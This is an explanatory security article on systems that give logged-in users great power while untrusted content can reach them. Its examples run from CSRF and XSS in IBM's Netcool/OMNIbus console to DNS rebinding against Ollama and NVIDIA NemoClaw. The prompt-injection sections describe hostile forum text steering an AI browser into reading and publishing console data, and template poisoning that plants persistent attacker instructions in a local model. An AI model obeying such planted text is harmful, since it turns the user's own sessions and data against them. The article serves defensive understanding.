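# Privileged systems assumed never to meet untrusted content while logged in (the "Omnibus flaw")

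## The assumption and the web security behind it

The Omnibus flaw is a security design error in which a system gives a logged-in user great power and its safety depends on the assumption that nobody will be logged in while untrusted content is within reach. Untrusted content is any text, page, file, message or request that an attacker could have written or altered, which includes most of the web and most of an ordinary inbox. Older examples of systems with the flaw are network management consoles, which engineers use to monitor and control the machines of a telephone company or a bank. Newer examples are AI browsers, which are browsers or browser extensions whose language model can read pages and act on them for the user.

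"Omnibus flaw" is a working name, not an established term. It may come from Netcool/OMNIbus, IBM's network management console, but no published source appears to record the phrase's origin. Security engineers have standard names for the parts of the problem, most of them older than AI browsers.

The flaw needs three conditions at once. The system has great power, such as the ability to restart a router, move money or read a mailbox. That power is available throughout a session, the period in which a site treats a browser as logged in. And untrusted content can reach the system during that session. Designers choose the power and the long session on purpose, often for good reasons, since an engineer in the middle of an outage does not want to type a password before every command. They assume that untrusted content will not reach the system. This may be true at first, if the console runs on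 a machine that nobody uses for anything else. It stops being true when somebody opens a second browser tab, even if the console itself has not changed.

The Omnibus flaw differs from an ordinary software bug, although attackers often get in through bugs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, distinguishes implementation bugs in AI agents, which vendors fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which patches don't change. In its view, treating the two as one problem led to two clean patch cycles in 2026 without reducing exposure.

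The flaw violates the principle of least privilege, an old rule that each part of a system should get only the power its job requires. *SoK* (2026), a survey of browsers' low-level attack surface, states that under this rule, privileged browser code must not handle untrusted web content. Browser makers know the rule well but do not always follow it. The process that drives the graphics chip has moderate privileges, yet it takes in shaders (small graphics programs) directly from web pages, and Firefox validates certificates inside its main browser process. Both are weak points for memory corruption, which happens at a much lower level of the system than user logins.

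### Sessions, cookies and ambient authority

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, is mostly stateless, so a server has no built-in way to tell that two requests came from the same person. Cookies provide one. When an administrator types a password into a console's login page, the server checks it and sends back a cookie, which is a short string. The browser stores the string and attaches it to later requests to that server. The server looks up the string, finds the administrator's account and carries out the request. This continues until the cookie expires or the administrator logs out, which may take minutes or months. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), the latest revision of the cookie standard, defines the mechanism as a way for servers to maintain a session over a protocol that has none.

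In the traditional design the browser attaches the cookie whoever caused the request. A click by the administrator produces a request with the ticket on it, and so does a line of code on a stranger's page. Security engineers call this ambient authority: power that attaches to every request automatically. A program that works this way only has to name a thing and an action, and the permission comes along by itself. (A door key works differently, because the person who wants the door open has to produce it.)

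The people who wrote the cookie standards already knew about these problems. An early warning, *Seeking feedback on Security Considerations*, circulated on a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Its draft text said that some browsers let remote parties issue requests from the user's machine, for instance through redirects and forms. In general, it advised against using cookies in new applications, and against relying on them for security in servers that did use them. Web developers kept relying on them. In a separate draft, West described cookies as "a form of ambient authority" that browsers attach by default. The IETF's steering group approved the latest revision of the standard in December 2025. Its announcement, IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025), acknowledged that cookies have "many historical infelicities" but that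 the whole internet uses them anyway.

### Two tabs

Ambient authority did little harm before web pages could run programs. The first browser, in 1990, could show headings, paragraphs, lists and images, and attackers targeted servers instead, according to *web security*, a set of Rutgers University course notes. A modern browser runs programs from every site the user opens, and a single page may draw on dozens of sources, so code from parties that might steal from one another runs in the same window.

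Browsers separate this code by origin, the combination of scheme (http or https), host and port. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read another origin's data.

Suppose an administrator has two browser tabs open. One shows the company's network console, where the administrator has been logged in since the start of the shift. The other shows a public forum with a suggested fix for a fault on the console. An attacker controls the forum page, or enough of it to run a script there.

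The script first tries to read the console's data, such as alarm lists, device names and passwords, from the other tab. The browser compares the two origins, finds that the hosts differ, and blocks the attempt. The script can also request a console page itself, but the browser withholds the contents of the reply unless the console has opted in to sharing them with the forum.

A page can still send requests to another site. The web has always let sites link to one another, load each other's images and submit forms to each other, and many legitimate pages depend on this. So the forum page can contain an invisible form addressed to the console, and the script can submit it while the administrator reads the page. The browser sends the request and, under the traditional cookie rules, attaches the administrator's session cookie. The console receives a well-formed command from a valid session and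 carries it out, for example by silencing an alarm or creating a new user account. The attacker can't read the reply, but for most purposes doesn't need to.

This is cross-site request forgery (CSRF). In the standard description, the application cannot sufficiently verify whether the user meant to send the request. Aqua Security's *CVE-2020-4199* (2020) repeats this description for a CSRF flaw in Netcool/OMNIbus.

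Developers commonly fix this in two ways. They can put an unguessable value, usually called a token, in each of the console's forms and reject any submission without it. The forum's script can send requests to the console but cannot read the responses, so it cannot learn the token or submit a valid form. Developers can also mark the session cookie with the SameSite attribute, which makes the browser omit the cookie from most requests that start on other sites. The W3C, the main web standards body, hosts a proposal for common rules under which browsers would block cookies on cross-site requests.

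SameSite doesn't protect a company's subdomains from each other, because it checks the site, which is a broader unit than the origin. For example, forum.company.example and console.company.example are two origins but one site, so an attacker who gets a script onto the staff forum passes a check that would stop the same script on a public forum. Both repairs also depend on somebody thinking to make them, and a developer who believes that nobody will ever open the console beside a hostile page has no reason to add a token.

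### When the script is already inside

The same-origin policy gives no protection once the attacker's script runs within the console's own pages, which is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. This usually happens when a console displays text that came from elsewhere, such as ticket titles or log lines, and its code inserts that text into the page without neutralising it first. The browser then runs any script in the text as part of the console's origin, so the script can read the page, pick up the anti-forgery token and send commands with the token attached.

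The best-known case is the Samy worm, which spread across the social network MySpace in 2005. Its script ran in a logged-in user's browser and used that user's real session to post a copy of the worm, which then ran in the browsers of the user's friends.

Putting several services on one host makes the problem worse because they share an origin, so the same-origin policy doesn't separate them. Google's *Browser Security Handbook, part 2*, an early guide for developers, said that companies integrating their services this way had no usable way to isolate untrusted content. In 2008, the developer Simon Willison quoted a summary of the situation on his blog. It said that the owner of any web page could find out where a visitor was logged in, attack the visitor's bank and webmail accounts, and use the browser to attack routers and printers on the local network. Browsers have since blocked some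 of these attacks, but the summary fairly describes what "untrusted content reaches the system" already meant before anyone had put a language model in a browser.

### The confused deputy

Request forgery has a precursor from before the web. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because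 the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did, for a reason unrelated to debugging. Engineers now use the term "confused deputy" for a program like this, which is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and explains why they fail. The compiler could reject any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject files in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. It could reject BILL, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. At Tymshare, the rule for opening a file eventually grew to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The staff then added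 a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to keep their authority separate. He argues for using capabilities, references that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. Since the customer has no capability for BILL, they could not name it as the destination.

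In the two-tab example, the browser is the deputy. The forum page supplies the command's address and content, and the administrator's cookie supplies the authority. Hardy also points out that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong, without being edited, when somebody gave the compiler its licence. A company that adds a language model to a browser does much the same to every website whose safety depended on how browsers used to behave.

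### Prompt injection

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and produces a continuation. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a web agent uses such a model. The agent sends the model the user's task together with the content of the current page. The model returns an instruction, such as to click the button labelled "Continue". The agent carries it out and repeats the process with the resulting page. At each step, the model receives the user's task and text written by a stranger in the same sequence.

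Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Willison (2025) attributed a successful prompt injection attack on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, to the way software joins trusted instructions and untrusted content into a single stream. He wrote that in nearly three years of attempts, nobody had shown a convincing way for a model to tell the two apart.

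Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and careless programs ran them. Developers solved this by sending the command and the data through separate channels, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. A developer can wrap the page text in markers, even random ones that an attacker cannot guess, and train the model to ignore instructions between them. But the markers are tokens too, and whether they work depends on the model's training and on what the attacker wrote. Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, describes the shift as going from website code to website code and content, since text and images may now end up as commands too. The problem extends beyond browsers. Krebs on Security (2026) reported the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent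 that runs on the user's computer, and described such agents as blurring the line between data and code.

The administrator might instead ask an AI browser to summarise the forum thread. Below the promised fix, one of the posts contains a passage written for AI assistants that presents a visit to the console as part of the task. If the model follows it, the agent goes to the console tab, reads the alarm list, and can publish it as a reply in the thread. The agent can therefore both send requests and read the responses, whereas the hostile script could only send. The same-origin policy doesn't block this, because no script from the forum touches the console. The anti-forgery token doesn't stop it either, since the agent fills in the console's own form with the token already in place. SameSite doesn't apply because the request starts on the console's own page. The server receives the same traffic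 that the administrator's own clicks would have produced.

It is also much easier to plant, because an attacker needs only an account on the forum, not a script running there. Shapira and colleagues assumed an attacker who could post comments or reviews, buy advertisements or write into shared documents, but could not run code or hijack a session. They tested four agents (OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator) with nine kinds of attack, including theft of passwords and local files and unauthorised use of the camera, and report success rates of 80 to 100 per cent. Most of their injections were written to look like help with the task, such as a note that a fuller analysis was available at another address, rather than as open commands to ignore earlier instructions. The agents date from 2025, and the researchers assumed a user who leaves the agent to work unsupervised,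 so the rates are not a forecast for current models.

Their account of how agents gain access to a logged-in session will probably stay accurate for longer. An agent that runs as a browser extension works inside the user's own browser and inherits every login there. A second design starts a clean browser on the user's machine, without cookies from the main one, but it can still log in during a task and reach local files. Remote agents run on a company's servers, but some of them let the user log in and then keep the login for later sessions. Only the extension has the user's access from the start, though the other two designs can gain much of it as they are used.

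An AI browser's failure rate, measured on ordinary pages or on last year's attacks, puts no upper limit on how often a patient attacker will succeed. Defenders of these browsers sometimes answer that all security is a matter of odds, since a guess will match a six-digit login code one time in a million and banks accept that risk. But the code is random, so the odds are the same for every account and a lucky guess against one customer is useless against the next. An attacker can take as long as necessary to find a paragraph that works on a model, and can then try it on everybody who uses that model.

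### The lethal trifecta

The best-known description of the danger in AI agents is Willison's "lethal trifecta", which he gave a talk on in August 2025. Willison considers an agent unsafe if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the data and send it to the attacker.

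The trifecta and the Omnibus flaw both involve untrusted content. Private data is one form of power, and in an AI browser it comes mainly from the user's sessions. The trifecta describes data theft, which requires a way to send the data out. The Omnibus flaw also covers damage, and an agent that shuts down a router on a stranger's instructions doesn't need a way to send data out. The trifecta doesn't require a session. A user who pastes a confidential contract into an assistant that can also open web pages has created the whole trifecta without logging in to anything.

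This affects which repairs look promising. Someone who thinks only of theft will try to stop data from leaving, which is hard in a browser because loading an image from an attacker's server can send data out in the image's address. Even if no data could leave, the agent could still issue commands on the console. Running the agent in a separate browser without the user's cookies prevents the theft and damage that depend on a login, as long as nobody logs in there. It also rules out much of what people want from an agent, such as answering email, which requires an account.

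## Network management consoles: IBM Netcool/OMNIbus

Netcool/OMNIbus collects fault messages from the machines in a large network and shows them in one list to the staff of an operations centre. When a digger cuts a cable, hundreds of devices may report trouble within seconds, and the operators use the list to work out what has failed. IBM's *Release notes* describe the product's purpose as "real-time, centralized monitoring of complex networks and IT domains". The product came from Micromuse, which IBM bought in 2006. In a press release for version 7, Micromuse (2004) said its users included the world's twenty largest telecommunications companies, as well as financial companies and government bodies.

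Operators can also act on an event by right-clicking it in the list, which opens a menu of tools, most of them written by the customer's administrators. IBM's *Tool behavior* lists four types. Script tools run JavaScript in the operator's browser, and command tools start a program. SQL tools change records in the event database, for instance to mark an alarm as acknowledged. CGI/URL tools run a program on the web server or open another address. Administrators decide which users may run each tool.

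A tool may simply ping a device. In one of IBM's training exercises, *Create a right-click tool*, students build one that deletes every event in the system. This is useful for resetting a practice machine, but on a live network it would empty the list that shows staff what is broken. Tools can also reach other systems. IBM's *Creating event management tools* describes using them to launch other products from the console, with prompts where operators may type login credentials. What one session can do therefore varies by customer.

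### From a desktop program to a browser tab

The console began as a desktop program. A review in Network Computing, written while Micromuse still owned the product, covered versions for Unix workstations, Windows NT and the web. The review described the web version, Webtop, as the product's future because it made most of the functions available remotely. A desktop client has its own connection to the server. A hostile web page open on the same machine could not use that connection because the browser held no cookie for it.

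The web version let casual users view Netcool in their browsers. eWeek's *NetCool Scalability Expanded* quoted a user at a large telephone company where such users worked on hundreds of projects. In August 2000, Cisco announced that the Australian telephone company Cable & Wireless Optus would offer business customers a monitoring service built on Netcool software. Customers could reach the service over the internet with a web browser. At least in this form, the console was therefore accessible from outside the closed network years before anyone published the flaws described below.

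The browser version, which IBM calls the Web GUI, long relied on Java applets, small programs that ran inside the page. The applets did not work with HttpOnly, a cookie setting that stops scripts in a site's pages from reading the cookie. According to IBM's *Tivoli Netcool/OMNIbus_GUI 8.1.0 Fix Pack Fix List*, the installer therefore switched HttpOnly off. IBM let it stay on from Fix Pack 29, after it had begun to retire the applets. Until then, if HttpOnly was off, a script that got into the console's pages could copy the session cookie and send it to an attacker, who could try to use the session from another machine.

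The list also includes a request to let the map editor, a separate program, reuse the browser's session instead of asking for a second login. This is reasonable for people who edit maps all day, but it also means that one login covers both programs.

### Three published scripting flaws

Three cross-site scripting (XSS) entries in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws show how an attacker's script could get into the Web GUI.

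IBM's *Cross-Site Scripting (XSS) vulnerability have been identified on Tool Prompt Configuration page* (2020) reported CVE-2020-4196, a cross-site scripting vulnerability on the page where administrators design prompts for tools. IBM did not name the vulnerable field.

IBM's *Multiple vulnerabilities is affecting Tivoli Netcool/OMNIbus WebGUI* (2021) covers CVE-2021-20336, a stored XSS flaw, in which the server saves a script and delivers it to later visitors. According to the fix list, the flaw is on the User Preferences and Map Resources pages. Maps are diagrams that operators use to monitor the network.

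CVE-2021-29820 appeared six months later in a second bulletin with the same title, *Multiple vulnerabilities is affecting Tivoli Netcool/OMNIbus WebGUI*. IBM did not name the affected page. The bulletin covers eleven flaws, nine of them XSS, and the fix list attributes the batch to a penetration test.

IBM scored all three cases as requiring the attacker to have an ordinary account on the console. The victim was another logged-in user whose browser loaded the affected page. IBM describes the effect in the same words each time, saying the script could change how the interface works and might lead to "credentials disclosure within a trusted session". A script in the page can send any request that the page's own buttons can send, with the victim's permissions. If the victim is an administrator, the script could add a tool to the right-click menu, or alter a prompt so that the next operator types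 a password into a form the attacker controls.

The attacker could be a junior operator, a contractor, or an outsider who has stolen either one's password. The untrusted content is text that a colleague appears to have typed into the console, so a rule against browsing the web from the operations centre would not have kept it out.

IBM fixed CVE-2021-29808, another flaw in the September bulletin, in Fix Pack 24. The fix removed the ability to run JavaScript from a map, which the tester had reported as a flaw. A customer had been relying on that ability and wanted it back, so in Fix Pack 27 IBM added a switch that reverses the security fix, for customers to use "at their own risk".

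### Text from the monitored devices

Netcool/OMNIbus is designed to show operators text from monitored devices. IBM's *About probes* describes the process. A probe, a small collecting program, splits a device's event data into pieces, adds information and assigns the results to the fields of an alert. The ObjectServer, the product's central database, stores the alert, and the event list displays it. Anyone who controls or can imitate a monitored device can therefore get text onto an operator's screen without having an account on the console. A dedicated administrator workstation would not help, because the console would still have to display this text.

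OMNIbus may or may not run this text as a script, but other vendors' consoles have done so. Rapid7's *Multiple Disclosures for Multiple Network Management Systems, Part 2* (2016) describes eleven flaws in CloudView, EventSentry, PRTG and NMIS. Eight were XSS flaws, and seven of those could be exploited through SNMP, a standard protocol for monitoring devices. A device that uses SNMP has text fields for its description, location and contact person. The researchers, Deral Heiland and Matthew Kienow, put scripts in such fields, and the consoles ran them in the browser of any logged-in user who viewed the device.

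They also sent script in traps, which are alarm messages that a device sends unprompted. NMIS's example configuration accepted traps from any sender. In CloudView, an attacker could inject script by entering it as the user name in a failed login over telnet, an old remote-access protocol. The console copied the name into its event log. In NMIS, a device's details window refreshed at intervals while it was open and ran the script again each time. The vendors fixed all eleven flaws before Rapid7 published them. The researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, observed that the staff who use these consoles usually have exceptional privileges on the network.

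The evidence for OMNIbus is mixed, and none of the three flaws above came from a device. The Web GUI does neutralise at least some event text. In Fix Pack 16, IBM repaired a fault that turned an ampersand in an event into its HTML code when an operator copied it, which happens only if software has been converting special characters. But administrators can mark a column of the event list as HTML, which makes the browser interpret its contents. If that column holds text from a device, its safety depends on what the probe or the Web GUI has already removed.

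Script tools are more worrying. Until Fix Pack 23, a script tool failed in one mode of the event viewer if an event field it used contained a quotation mark. IBM listed this as an ordinary malfunction, but a quotation mark in data can break a script only if the software has pasted the data into the script's code. Text that can break code this way can often be written to change what the code does. IBM did not report that anyone had done this, so the entry suggests risky construction but does not prove that an attack would work.

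Event text can also change what a tool does even if it contains no script. The ping program in IBM's *CGI tools* takes its target from the Node field of the selected event. A ping is harmless, but a customer's own tool might use the same field to choose which machine to restart.

### How the flaws come to score 5.4

Vendors rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each a base score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, publishes the formula. An assessor describes the flaw in a short string called a vector, and each choice in the vector has a fixed weight. IBM gave CVE-2020-4196 and CVE-2021-29820 the same vector, which consists of these eight choices:

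| Metric | Choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: the attacker can work remotely | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low: no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | Low: an ordinary account | 0.68 |
| User interaction (UI) | Required: the victim must do something | 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Changed: the harm falls outside the flawed component | Changes the formulas |
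| Confidentiality (C) | Low | 0.22 |
| Integrity (I) | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | None | 0 |

Scope is "changed" because the flaw is in the web server but the script runs in the victim's browser. A changed scope raises the weight for low privileges from 0.62 to 0.68, selects a different impact formula and multiplies the final sum by 1.08.

The calculation starts with exploitability, or how easy the attack is:

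8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.62 = 2.268

Next come the three impact weights, combined so that they cannot add up to more than 1:

1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.3916

The impact formula for a changed scope turns this into a subscore:

7.52 × (0.3916 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.3916 − 0.02)^15 = 2.727

The last term is tiny here and matters only for severe flaws. The base score is then:

1.08 × (2.268 + 2.727) = 5.395

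CVSS rounds scores up to the next tenth, which gives 5.4, or "medium". CVE Details' *CVE-2021-29821* lists the same subscores, 2.3 and 2.7, for a related flaw with the same vector.

If the attack requires no action from the victim, the weight for user interaction rises from 0.62 to 0.85, which raises exploitability from 2.268 to 3.110. The total becomes 1.08 × (3.110 + 2.727) = 6.303, which rounds up to 6.4.

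Assessors disagree about which of these applies. Enginsight's *CVE-2021-20336* lists two scores for the stored flaw. IBM gives it 6.4 and treats the attack as needing no user action, while NIST, the US standards institute, gives it 5.4 and treats user action as required. IBM's choice seems closer to the truth for console operators, because they keep the console open for a whole shift and the attacker does not have to persuade them to do anything unusual. NIST's choice does have some basis, since the script does nothing until somebody opens the page.

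The formula has no input for the victim's privileges. "Privileges required" refers to the attacker's account, so its rating is the same whether the victim is a trainee or the chief administrator. The victim's privileges can affect the score only through the impact ratings, which IBM set to Low. If an assessor rated confidentiality and integrity High because the script can do whatever an administrator can do, and changed nothing else, the score would be 8.7.

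There is a reasonable case for Low, because IBM has to publish a single score for all customers and cannot know which tools each has attached to the console. CVSS accounts for those differences in an environmental score, which customers calculate themselves, as IBM's bulletins remind them. A telephone company whose right-click menu can restart routers has good reason to recalculate the score. If it prioritizes repairs by the published number alone, it will fix these flaws after many that could do it less harm.

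CVSS also scores each flaw separately. The bulletin that covers CVE-2021-29820 also covers CVE-2021-29811, a flaw in which the product stored user credentials in plain text that an administrator could read. IBM scored it 4.9, partly because the attacker already had to be an administrator. But a script running in an administrator's session has that administrator's permissions, so somebody with an ordinary account might have used one of the XSS flaws to reach the stored credentials, although both flaws are rated medium.

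### Server-side repairs

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) needs different fixes from XSS. These fixes give the server evidence of where a request came from, which the session cookie can't provide.

An anti-CSRF token is evidence that a request came from the application's own pages, because pages on other sites cannot read the token. IBM added such a token to one administration page of the Web GUI in Fix Pack 18 to fix CVE-2020-4199. Aqua Security lists the flaw with a severity score of 4.3 and a low impact on integrity, and says the attacker needs no account.

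The server can also check the Origin header. When a page submits a form to another site, the browser sends the page's origin in this header, and scripts on the page cannot change it. If the origin is a public forum, the server refuses the command. A developer can add this check once, in front of the whole product, whereas every form needs its own token.

Browsers usually omit the Origin header when a user follows a link or a page loads an image. Both actions send GET requests, which are meant to fetch data without changing it. The Origin check is safe only if the console follows that rule, and the Web GUI did not always follow it. A bug report in its first fix pack involves a GET request that registers an event filter, which determines which alarms appear in a list, with an option to overwrite.

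SameSite cookies have a similar gap. Under the Lax setting, the browser withholds the cookie from forms that other sites submit but still sends it when the user follows a link. The Strict setting withholds it in both cases, so an engineer who clicks a link to the console in a trouble ticket arrives as if logged out.

A script inside the console passes all of these checks because its requests come from the console. Output escaping keeps the script from running. Before the server puts text into a page, it replaces the characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters, so the operator sees the attacker's script as a line of odd text.

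The right way to escape text depends on where it will go. Quotation marks are dangerous in JavaScript, percent signs are dangerous in web addresses, and HTML has its own list of dangerous characters. The Web GUI sends the same event fields to all three. Developers have to escape enough to keep scripts out without escaping so much that customers complain. IBM's fix list includes tools that failed on percent signs, spaces that the software encoded twice, and a filter editor that stopped working properly after a security fix escaped its contents.

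Fix Pack 30 added a second layer of protection, a configurable Content-Security-Policy header that restricts which scripts the browser may run. A strict policy is hard to apply in a console whose administrators write their own scripts.

### The flaws persist

Customers still ask IBM about the older problems. *How to ensure that there are CSRF prevention on WebGUI?*, an IBM support page last modified in May 2025, describes a customer whose security team had flagged the console as open to CSRF. In Fix Pack 38, which also repaired library flaws catalogued in 2025, IBM noted that several fields on the tool prompt page, the same page involved in CVE-2020-4196, did not check for script. This time the script appeared in the form but did not run.

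Consoles also inherit flaws from the software they run on. IBM (2026) warned in January that Netcool Configuration Manager, a related product, was vulnerable to XSS through WebSphere, its application server. The OMNIbus Web GUI also includes WebSphere, so an earlier XSS flaw in WebSphere's administration console reached OMNIbus customers too.

A more serious case followed in 2026. Halo Security's *IBM Tivoli System Automation Application Manager and WebSphere Application Server Cross-Site Scripting* describes CVE-2026-11707, an XSS flaw on the login page of the WebSphere administration console. An administrator who follows an attacker's link to that page runs the attacker's script. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.3 ("critical"), which the formula gives when the attacker needs no account, the victim has to click, and the assessor rates the impact on confidentiality and integrity as High. Halo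 Security rates the affected consoles four out of five for how likely they are to face the public internet.

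## Home routers and local AI services: trusting the private network

The Netcool console required a login, but some systems carry out any command that reaches them from the private network, because their designers expected only the household or the computer's owner to be there. In this variant of the Omnibus flaw, privilege comes from network position, which means being on the right Wi-Fi or running on the same computer. The user cannot log out of a network position, so the privilege is available whenever the device is on.

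A home router's firewall normally rejects connections that start outside the home, which makes trusting the private network look reasonable. But a browser inside the home fetches and runs code from outside, and that code's requests start on the private side of the firewall.

### Drive-by pharming

Pharming means sending people to a fake site even though they typed the genuine address. The attacker usually tampers with DNS, the system that translates names such as bank.example into the numerical addresses computers use. A home router gives the computers connected to it a DNS server to use, so whoever controls that setting can choose which address each name leads to.

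Owners configure a home router through web pages that the router serves. Manufacturers generally blocked these pages from the internet side and allowed them from inside the home, and some concluded that the router needed no password. *Drive-By Pharming* (Stamm, Ramzan and Jakobsson, 2006) showed that a web page could still change a router's settings.

The attacker's page first had to find the router. A small Java applet could reveal the visitor's private address, and most routers had the lowest address in the same range. Each address took about three seconds to try, so a full search could take up to 20 minutes, but a good guess cut this to a few seconds. A script on the page then identified the router's model by trying to load images that were each unique to one model, and sent the same request that the router's settings form would have sent. The same-origin policy did not prevent this, because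 the script only had to detect whether an image had loaded.

If the router had no password, it accepted the attacker's commands because they came from inside the home network. A factory password added very little protection, because every router of the same model had the same one and the attacker's page supplied it.

The researchers tested a D-Link DI-524 with its factory settings. Their web page changed the router's DNS server, and they saw the computer's lookups go to the new address. In another test, a page made it possible to administer the router from the internet, and their server then replaced its firmware (built-in software). In the 2007 conference version, Stamm, Ramzan and Jakobsson ran a rogue DNS server, and fake pages appeared at the addresses of popular sites. They also built similar attacks for a Linksys WRT54GS and a NetGear WGR614.

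The researchers multiplied two figures to estimate how many people were exposed. An informal survey had found that half of home users had a router with a default password or none, and web statistics suggested that 95 per cent allowed JavaScript. The product is 47.5 per cent, which they put at 62 million Americans in the 2006 report and hundreds of millions of users worldwide in the 2007 paper. The informal survey is the weak part of the estimate. The estimate also counts everyone who met both conditions, whichever router they owned, although the researchers had tried only three models.

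Criminals did use the method. In January 2008, *Drive-by Pharming and attacks against network infrastructure* (Kohlenberg, 2008) reported that the security company Symantec had seen attackers reconfigure home routers through emails and malicious or hacked websites.

A password that the attacker cannot guess stops the attack as Stamm and colleagues described it. They proposed using each router's serial number, often printed on the bottom of the unit, as its factory password, which would protect owners who did not know about the danger. A malicious page could still be used to attack the router while the owner was logged in, but that is ordinary request forgery, which the usual anti-forgery token prevents.

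### DNS rebinding

The script in these attacks could send commands but could not read the router's pages. DNS rebinding removes that limit. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker registers a domain and runs the DNS server that answers for it. When the victim opens a page there, the server gives the public address of the attacker's website, and the browser loads the page.
2. The attacker changes the answer to a private address. This may be the router's address or 127.0.0.1, the "loopback" address, which on any computer means that same computer.
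3. A script on the page sends another request to the same name. The browser looks the name up again, receives the private address and connects to it.
4. The browser compares origins. The scheme, host name and port are all the same as before, so the script may read the reply.

The trick works because an origin contains a hostname, not an IP address. The script can now send requests to the local service and read the responses. Anti-forgery tokens do not help, since the script can read them from the form.

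Rebinding lets the attacker's script reach the private network, but it doesn't give the script the user's login session. Browsers store cookies by host name, so a request to the attacker's domain carries that domain's cookies and not the ones the user got by logging in to the router. A service that trusts requests because they come from the private network will therefore accept the script's requests, but one with a proper login will reject them.

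Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, had no login. Doussot (2024), in *Technical Advisory*, reported that a web page could use rebinding to reach Ollama, chat with the user's models, delete them and copy files off the computer. The rebinding could take as little as three seconds. Ollama's developers wrote a fix on the day they received the details and released it six days later, in March 2024.

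### NVIDIA NemoClaw

The same weakness reappeared in 2026 in a product meant to make AI agents safer. NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March to run agents such as OpenClaw inside a sandbox, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026). The sandbox, OpenShell, limits the files, network connections and processes the agent can reach. The agent's model can run on a cloud service or, through Ollama, on the user's own machine. Running it locally keeps code and prompts off other companies' servers.

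*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) traced the flaw to the connection between the sandbox and the model. Ollama normally listens only on the loopback address, which other machines cannot reach. OpenShell runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own network, so the agent cannot reach the host's loopback address. NemoClaw worked around this by starting Ollama so that it listened on every network interface. The installer's message to the user still gave Ollama's location as "localhost".

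Ollama used two checks to keep web pages out. The first accepted any request whose Origin header matched its Host header, where the browser puts the name it is connecting to. After rebinding, both headers contain the attacker's domain, so they match. The second rejected requests whose Host header did not name the local machine. According to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), Luz said that Ollama had added this second check in response to the 2024 disclosure. The check would have stopped the attack, but Ollama skipped it whenever it was listening beyond the loopback address, perhaps because people who share Ollama across a network may call it by names its developers cannot predict. NemoClaw had made Ollama listen beyond that address so that the container could reach it, and this disabled the check.

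The attack had few preconditions. The victim had to be running an affected version of NemoClaw with local Ollama, and had to visit the attacker's page once in a browser that let public pages connect to local addresses. The attacker had to serve that page on Ollama's port number. Someone on the same network, such as a guest on the office Wi-Fi, could connect to Ollama directly, without the web page.

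Once connected, an attacker could run prompts on the victim's graphics card, delete models or read the machine's name. Itach and Luz wanted to plant lasting instructions. They first considered hiding them in the system prompt stored with the model, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, but OpenClaw overrides that prompt with its own. They then changed the model's template, which turns the list of messages into the single text that the model reads, so that it added the attacker's words to every system prompt. The added words remained in new conversations and affected every program that used the model.

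A developer can at least label text from a web page or an email as untrusted, but here the hostile text arrives inside the agent's own instructions, so it would not carry that label.

The user could find the change, so Itach and Luz overstate slightly when they call it invisible. Ollama will show a model's template on request, which is how an attacker would get the original to modify. An owner who compared the two versions would see the extra text, though few would have a reason to look.

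The researchers gave the agent the same prompt before and after a visit to the hostile page, and the second answer contained their marker. The Hacker News reported that they had tested the chain on macOS with Firefox. The test showed that a page could permanently change the model's behaviour. The worse outcomes they listed, such as stolen documents or weaknesses planted in the user's code, would also depend on whether the model followed the attacker's instructions and on what the agent could reach. A sandbox gives limited protection because users connect agents to code repositories, cloud services and company messaging so that the agents can do useful work.

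### NVIDIA's response

The researchers told NVIDIA about the flaw before publishing their report. The flaw was added to the public catalogue as CVE-2026-65105 on 25 August 2026, the day the report came out. The Hacker News knew of no real-world attacks then.

Sources differ on which version fixed the problem. The entry covers NemoClaw for Linux, and stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) lists versions up to 0.0.25 as affected. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 had fixed the problem on macOS and Linux, and that Windows users had only a warning. A cautious user on macOS or Linux would run version 0.0.35 or later.

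The severity score is also debatable. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) shows that NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.1, or "high", with an integrity impact of "none", which means an attacker cannot alter anything. But the researchers had overwritten part of a model. With integrity set to "high", the CVSS formula gives 8.8.

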